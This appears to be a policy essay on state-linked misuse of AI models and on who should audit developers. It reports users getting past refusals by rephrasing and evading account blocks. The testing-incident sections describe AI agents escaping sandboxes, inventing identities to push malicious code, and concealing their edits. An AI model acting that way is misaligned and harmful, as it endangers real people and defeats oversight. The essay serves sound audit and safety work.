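Anthropic's September 2026 report described nine influence operations, four of which it tied to governments or state institutions. It rated eight of the nine: one in Category 4, three in Category 3, three in Category 2 and one in Category 1. A Russian working in the Central African Republic ran the Category 4 operation, and an FM radio station broadcast his material daily. Claude wrote scripts for him and staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It refused to write accusations that named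 real people as militants, which might have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead.

### Surveillance systems built with Claude

Anthropic's surveillance cases are more worrying, because in several of them Claude did work that would otherwise have needed a team.

| Operation | What Claude did | Refusals | Known effect |
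|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant for Mali's state intelligence service | Designed and helped build a system to intercept calls and messages from about 25 million SIM cards | None reported | The system runs on local computers, and banning the consultant did not stop it |
| Two Iranian security units | Helped build a browser extension that harvested identities; analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts | Refused explicit profiling and propaganda, but not many of the requests for software | The extension went into use |
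| Chinese police and state security accounts | Wrote daily briefings and guidance naming ten citizens for "control" | Refused one report, then gave way when the user rephrased | Anthropic reports no outcome for the ten |
| Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled possible informants; wrote and translated messages in Syrian Arabic | Declined covert interrogation and mass production of fake identities | Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone was recruited |
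| Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | None reported | One office took over the work of many teams |

Anthropic has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies, but only low confidence in its view that a contractor for Chinese state security ran the Syrian operation.

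In Mali, the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant before the system wrote an intelligence file on a phone number. Building a telephone database or a police search tool may be legitimate work, but a request to remove a legal check is a much stronger sign of misuse. A model can learn to treat such a request as a warning sign, and an auditor can test whether it does.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly. In one of the Chinese cases Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

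### What tests before release could show

As with the hacking cases, outsiders can't match these operations to particular system cards, because the threat reports rarely name model versions. But outsiders can still compare the tests developers have published with the kinds of misuse that occurred.

Of the tests done before release, Anthropic's malicious-coding test is the closest to the Iranian case. The Claude 4 models passed it almost perfectly with extra safeguards on, but many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software later got past Anthropic's safeguards. The units may have used a different model. Even if they didn't, the results don't conflict, because the test measured how Claude handled requests that revealed their purpose, and a request for a browser extension that reads profile names looks like ordinary web development.

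The propaganda test for Apertus, the Swiss open-weight model, checked only whether free detectors recognised its texts as AI writing, but operators edit a model's output. OpenAI found articles from which someone had removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT. The Iranian articles had to satisfy human editors, who may not have used a detector.

OpenAI's replay of past conversations grades single replies, so it would probably miss these operations too. Better tests would imitate the recorded cases. A tester could rephrase each refused request several times, as the Chinese police user did, and count how often the model complies. The tester could also spend weeks building a surveillance system one harmless component at a time and record when, if ever, the model refuses or its filters block a request. Even a bad result would not automatically trigger any action under most developers'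 safety policies, because their thresholds concern weapons and hacking.

### What a wide audit can still examine

A wide audit can find more outside the model. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance without consent, and an auditor can compare that rule with the refusal training examples and the filters' instructions. If the examples include requests for a file on a dissident but none for software that compiles such files, the auditor has found the weakness that the Iranian units later exploited.

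Account checks are just as testable. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the Iranian propagandists in its report got around this with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. A lone operator in Bangladesh, with no proven link to a state, rotated through 29 accounts. Auditors could try the same tricks and report how many of their accounts stay open, and for how long.

Detecting coordinated accounts is harder because propaganda and marketing look alike. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts each time. A Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, which is easy to spot, but used the same template to advertise shops. An auditor should therefore test imitation propaganda campaigns alongside real marketing work and count false alarms as well as detections.

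Whether the developer can connect such requests depends on what it logs. Several operators kept their instructions in files that Claude reread in every session. Anthropic linked one of these operators to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and that operator's file set out a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. A log of only the typed prompts would miss the most incriminating text. Fuller logs also reduce other users' privacy, so an auditor should report what the developer keeps and for how long.

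Two of Anthropic's nine influence investigations began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and one from OpenAI. Developers therefore need someone to receive and act on such tips, and an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that they have such a person.

Speed of detection matters most for surveillance. Anthropic banned a commercial vendor's account while the vendor's system for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf was still a pilot. The system was already sorting social media users by location and political leaning, but Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had begun later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets. In Mali, the ban came after the system was already running. The most useful figure an auditor could obtain is how far a mock surveillance project gets before the developer notices.

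Filters, logs and eligibility belong in the assessment before release, because the developer decides on them then and these decisions determine whether anyone will notice a campaign. Reviewing them is not an audit of the model in the narrow sense, and Mökander and colleagues would put much of it under governance. An auditor should therefore report findings about the service separately from findings about the model, so that nobody reads "good monitoring" as "a model unsuited to propaganda". The findings about the service also do not apply to an open-weight copy, which has no central log. One audit of the monitoring can serve several releases, as long as the developer repeats it when it adds features such as long-term memory.

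### Whether such misuse justifies a delay

Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments support a stronger objection, that holding back one model prevents almost nothing if every model can write and translate. There is a good deal of evidence for this. The campaign against Takaichi continued after ChatGPT refused. Users in China's "cyber special operations" were already running open-weight models on their own computers. One likely Chinese network kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI, the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that Russian users promoted with ChatGPT, had an elaborate website but a small audience. The Council on Foreign Relations also judged its reach modest.

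There is some evidence that influence operations are gaining reach. None of the operations in OpenAI's first published findings, in May 2024, rated above Category 2, The Record reported. In early 2025, a Chinese operation that planted articles in Latin American newspapers reached Category 4, though OpenAI thinks the operators may have paid for some of the space. Dark Clark reached Category 5 in 2026. But investigators may have become better at tracing effects, and the models did little to cause the largest effect. The ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI lowered the "Stop News" campaign from Category 3 to Category 2 after French investigators showed that its apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

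Low view counts do not show that surveillance does little harm, because a file on a dissident harms that person as soon as one official reads it. One consultant in Mali built a surveillance system for a whole country's phones, and a user who knew no Arabic kept up a recruitment effort in Syrian dialect for several days. Other models could probably have done the same work, so the added harm from any single release may be small. But if every developer reasons that way, states can get the help they need from any model.

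Delaying a release solely because of state-linked surveillance and propaganda would be hard to defend, since the operators could keep using the models already on sale. A better requirement is that the developer show, before release, that it can detect imitation campaigns and long surveillance projects within a stated time. The developer can prepare without delaying the new model by testing its monitoring on the models it already sells.

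## Who should carry out the audit

Somebody has to check whether a developer's tests and monitoring work as well as it believes. Four criteria help in choosing that auditor:

- **Access.** The auditor can examine everything a structural audit covers, from the weights to the release setup.
- **Independence.** The auditor can report an unwelcome finding without losing income, access or a job.
- **Knowledge of state threats.** The auditor knows how intelligence services, police forces and their contractors work, which may take secret information.
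- **Safe testing.** The auditor can run a model with its safeguards off without harming outsiders or losing the weights.

No candidate does well on all four criteria. The developer employs the people with the most access, and governments, which have their own interests, employ those with secret intelligence.

### The developer's internal auditors

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Listed companies and banks normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) examines how AI developers could set one up, partly because of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing the most serious risks adequately.

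Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. Model-level audits test abilities and refusals. System-level audits check the protection of the weights, the monitoring of users and the response to incidents. Governance-level audits look at who decides on a release and what they know at the time. Model-level findings go out of date fastest because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Governance findings last longest, but a company can look well run in its documents and still fail in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known flaws unpatched.

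System-level audits are probably the most useful against state-linked misuse, because much in the recorded cases depended on how soon the developer noticed the misuse. They can show whether a developer would detect a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed, so they don't replace tests of the model.

A developer can have its own employees carry out the audit, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality, and some may be checking controls they recently helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but the developer has to share more confidential information with it. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. METR has already worked roughly this way for Anthropic, reviewing the company's report on the risk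 of sabotage by its models through written answers, interviews and a checklist, largely without inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence.

What the auditors may see largely determines what they can conclude:

| Information | Examples | What the audit loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | A sound plan, and any real check on the board |
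| Procedural | System documentation, evaluation methods | The ability to judge whether controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Evidence that staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Weights, logs, training procedures | Assurance about the model, and much of the assurance about monitoring |

Technical information is the most dangerous kind to share. Gomez and colleagues suggest sharing it in sealed workrooms, with time limits and supervised sessions. They say that auditors who still can't get this information should state openly that they offer only limited assurance.

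Timing is a harder problem because companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. About three releases could pass between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest faster reviews of six to eight weeks for urgent questions, and automated, continuous checks of systems such as logging. An eight-week review would still take about half the time between releases.

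Internal auditors have the best access of any candidate. They can also read the account records that have produced most of the public evidence on state-linked misuse. Their weakness is a lack of independence, because they report to a board that can keep their findings private.

### Outside evaluators

American developers have promised to add outside auditors to their internal checks. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page accord. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reads the reports. The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*,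 the companies later agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

Existing evaluators have had uneven access. When METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b for dangerous fine-tuning, it worked from documents about the method. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, could read the internal chain of thought of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI limited how much Apollo could read and for how long.

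In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can receive model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

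This is close to the access a structural audit needs, but the assignments are mainly about misalignment. As ITPro describes them, none of the four will study what a foreign intelligence service could do with the models. An evaluator could study this with the same checkpoints and monitoring systems, so it would be fairly easy to add to the assignments.

Payment is the usual threat to an auditor's independence. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and can replace it the next year if dissatisfied. Gomez and colleagues add that a firm has a further conflict of interest if it also sells advice or tools to the company it audits. Irregular is in a similar position because it tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI and has a commercial reason to keep them as customers. That doesn't make its results wrong, but readers should know about the relationship.

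Evaluators can sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Goodfire will also publish its discoveries, although its work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers. An evaluator is in a much stronger position if it and the developer agree on its right to publish before testing starts, when neither knows the result.

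*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that American officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. An evaluator that wants a model delayed could be biased towards alarming results, just as one that depends on a developer's fees could be biased towards reassuring ones. Publishing the methods and evidence is a remedy for both biases.

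A private evaluator's limited knowledge of state threats is harder to fix. The evaluator can read developers' threat reports and hire experienced hackers, but it doesn't normally know what an intelligence agency knows about rival states.

### Government institutes

A government institute can use that knowledge in its tests. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cited this as an advantage of state evaluators. That August, the U.S. AI Safety Institute began testing models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

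In May 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

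This is the best combination of model access and secret knowledge that any American auditor is known to have. But ability tests fall short of a structural audit, because they don't cover the training record or how the developer would identify a spy among its customers.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability. Officials finished it by their August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

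Some secrecy is justified, because published tasks would end up in training data and a detailed account of what officials fear could help attackers. But the government could say which models it tests, how long before release, and what happens after a bad result, without revealing any tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Outsiders have little but faith to rely on when both the method and the results are secret. The testing is also narrow, since a hacking test covers neither surveillance nor propaganda.

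Critics also doubt the institute's independence. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the renamed institute, CAISSI, has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments and has no permanent head, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its annual budget is $10 million, far less than its British counterpart receives. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the institute can't easily disprove it without publishing its assessments.

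AISI is further from American politics, but it depends on American companies for access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

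In October the British government announced that AISI would again get models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on how long this would last: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed". Foreign institutes can give a second opinion that the American government doesn't control, but only as long as that government allows it.

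### Accidents during testing

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that in ten of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, which used seven models, AI agents had gone beyond the test and taken 19 actions against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm,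 but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the runs were not independent and these rates are only a rough guide.

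AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so they didn't break out of a sealed environment. AISI also made mistakes. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The alarm came from general network security monitoring, not a system for watching tests. AISI admits that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

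AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work.

Private testers had trouble too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations from a test environment run by Irregular. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that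 OpenAI's models also reached the internet during tests by Irregular. When a specialist firm serves several developers, one mistake can therefore affect all of them.

Developers testing alone did no better. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 2 September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for about a month.

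The three kinds of tester differed more in how quickly they noticed incidents. AISI's incident began on 25 July, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. Anthropic's cases dated back to April, but it found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 runs. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed.

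Anthropic's later account shows why an outside check is useful even when a developer is being candid. The company first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller study, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR, so METR's investigation improved the record before it had properly begun. METR's agreement runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. Both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

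Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models for several weeks. It resumed them with a new classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Such tools reduce the danger but don't remove it. Separate monitors that read a model's chain of thought afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In a replica of that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

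In October, three US government agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for such tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. Testers should allow connections only to approved addresses, expect agents to find any misconfiguration, be able to stop an agent quickly and use independent external auditors.

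The record gives no reason to think that a government, a private firm or a developer is inherently safer as a tester. Safety depends on the test environment, which a tester can have inspected before anyone hands over a model without safeguards. AISI is arranging for METR to review its incident. A standing requirement for such reviews would be a small burden compared with another attack on real systems, but it would be harder on the smallest evaluators, some of whom might have to use a larger body's test environment.

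### What the law requires

Almost none of this work is compulsory. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can do the testing themselves. The European Commission can order its own evaluation and appoint independent experts, but developers don't need its approval to release a model. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could close this audit gap if developers gave them structured access.

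California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring an outside determination of safety and the ability to shut a model down. Its successor, SB 53, requires neither. Instead, developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within a short deadline, an approach the industry welcomed as more flexible. Seth and Sankarapu also list civil penalties among the provisions that disappeared, but SB 53 does allow fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state can also sue after harm has occurred. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents involving a "loss of control".

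Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The technical standard for these assessments mostly covers training data and the content of answers, including answers on political subjects. The rules don't apply to models not offered to the public in mainland China. Unlike most other review systems, this one can stop a release, but it would probably miss most of the misuse in the recorded cases. The rules exist to protect the state from what a model says. They aren't meant to protect dissidents from the state, and Chinese police and security bodies were behind several of the cases.

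| Rule | Who checks the model | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer; the Commission may run its own evaluation | Not by default, as no approval is needed |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | No; the state can fine it |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | An outside party as well as the developer | Never took effect |
| China, 2023 rules | The developer and the authorities | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
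| American testing framework, 2026 | Government testers, if the developer takes part | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | An auditor that the developer hires | No |

The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If Congress does so, the most valuable additions for a misuse audit would be a requirement to publish the auditor's conclusions and a rule about who chooses the auditor.

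### Dividing the work

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Knowledge of state threats | Safe testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal audit | Best | Weak | Good on its own users, little secret intelligence | Mixed; OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 |
| Private evaluators | From documents only to checkpoints and training data | Moderate, since developers hire them and grant access | Mostly from public reports | Mixed; one firm's fault affected two developers |
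| CAISSI | Models without safeguards, in classified settings | Good towards developers, doubtful towards the White House | Strong | Little public evidence |
| AISI | Similar, when the United States allows it | Good, but its access is insecure | Strong | Serious failure in July 2026, quick detection, reforms since |

Internal auditors, private evaluators and government institutes have different strengths, so it makes sense to split the audit among them. Internal auditors would examine the training record and logs continuously, since they can do so without confidential material leaving the company. Private evaluators would check the developer's claims about its safeguards, run mock propaganda and surveillance campaigns from unannounced accounts, and publish the results. A government institute would test the model's hacking and weapons abilities against classified threat profiles. Each would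 have to share its findings with the others, because a government's warning about a particular group is useful only if somebody checks whether the developer's filters would catch that group.

Somebody also has to be able to act on the combined result. In the United States and Britain, that is still mostly the developer, although governments have blunt tools such as the export controls that shut off Fable 5. A regulator that doesn't do the testing would be better placed to decide, because it would have no results of its own to defend.

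The most common objection is capture, meaning that auditors come to serve the companies they audit. Splitting the work among several bodies helps a little, because a developer would have to influence more of them, but they all depend on the developer for access. A stronger protection would be for developers to pay into a common fund from which a regulator hires the auditors. The regulator could be captured too, so publication would still matter.

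Developers can also object to the delay, since a rival may release a stronger model during an eight-week audit. But much of the audit can be done before the model is finished. Auditors can examine monitoring, account checks and training data, and work on checkpoints during training, which would leave a few final tests for the end. Late changes to the model could undo some of that work, and the developer would have to report them.

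Each extra auditor gives thieves another place where they could steal weights or an unreleased model. The break-in at a vendor's evaluation sandbox showed that this risk is real. Gomez and colleagues' sealed rooms and supervised sessions on the developer's own servers address the risk, but they make the audit somewhat less independent because the developer controls the room. For hacking tests with a government institute, it may be worth sending the model to a classified facility instead. There is little reason to send weights to an evaluator that only checks filters and account rules.

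The hardest objection to using the state as auditor is that it may want to exploit what it finds. A government that learns before anyone else that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software may want to use that ability for spying, and may prefer that the developer not weaken it. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, helped write the October testing practices. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supported AISI's reforms. There is no public evidence that either country has misused a test in this way, and the defenders in these agencies have good reasons to want dangerous models contained. But if the tests were secret, such misuse would be very difficult to detect.

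A government auditor, such as CAISI in the US or AISI in the UK, is also unlikely to expose misuse by its own government. The state-linked cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published mostly involve China, Russia and Iran. Private evaluators with a firm right to publish are the better choice for examining versions of a model that a developer builds for its home government, though they would need security clearances from that government.
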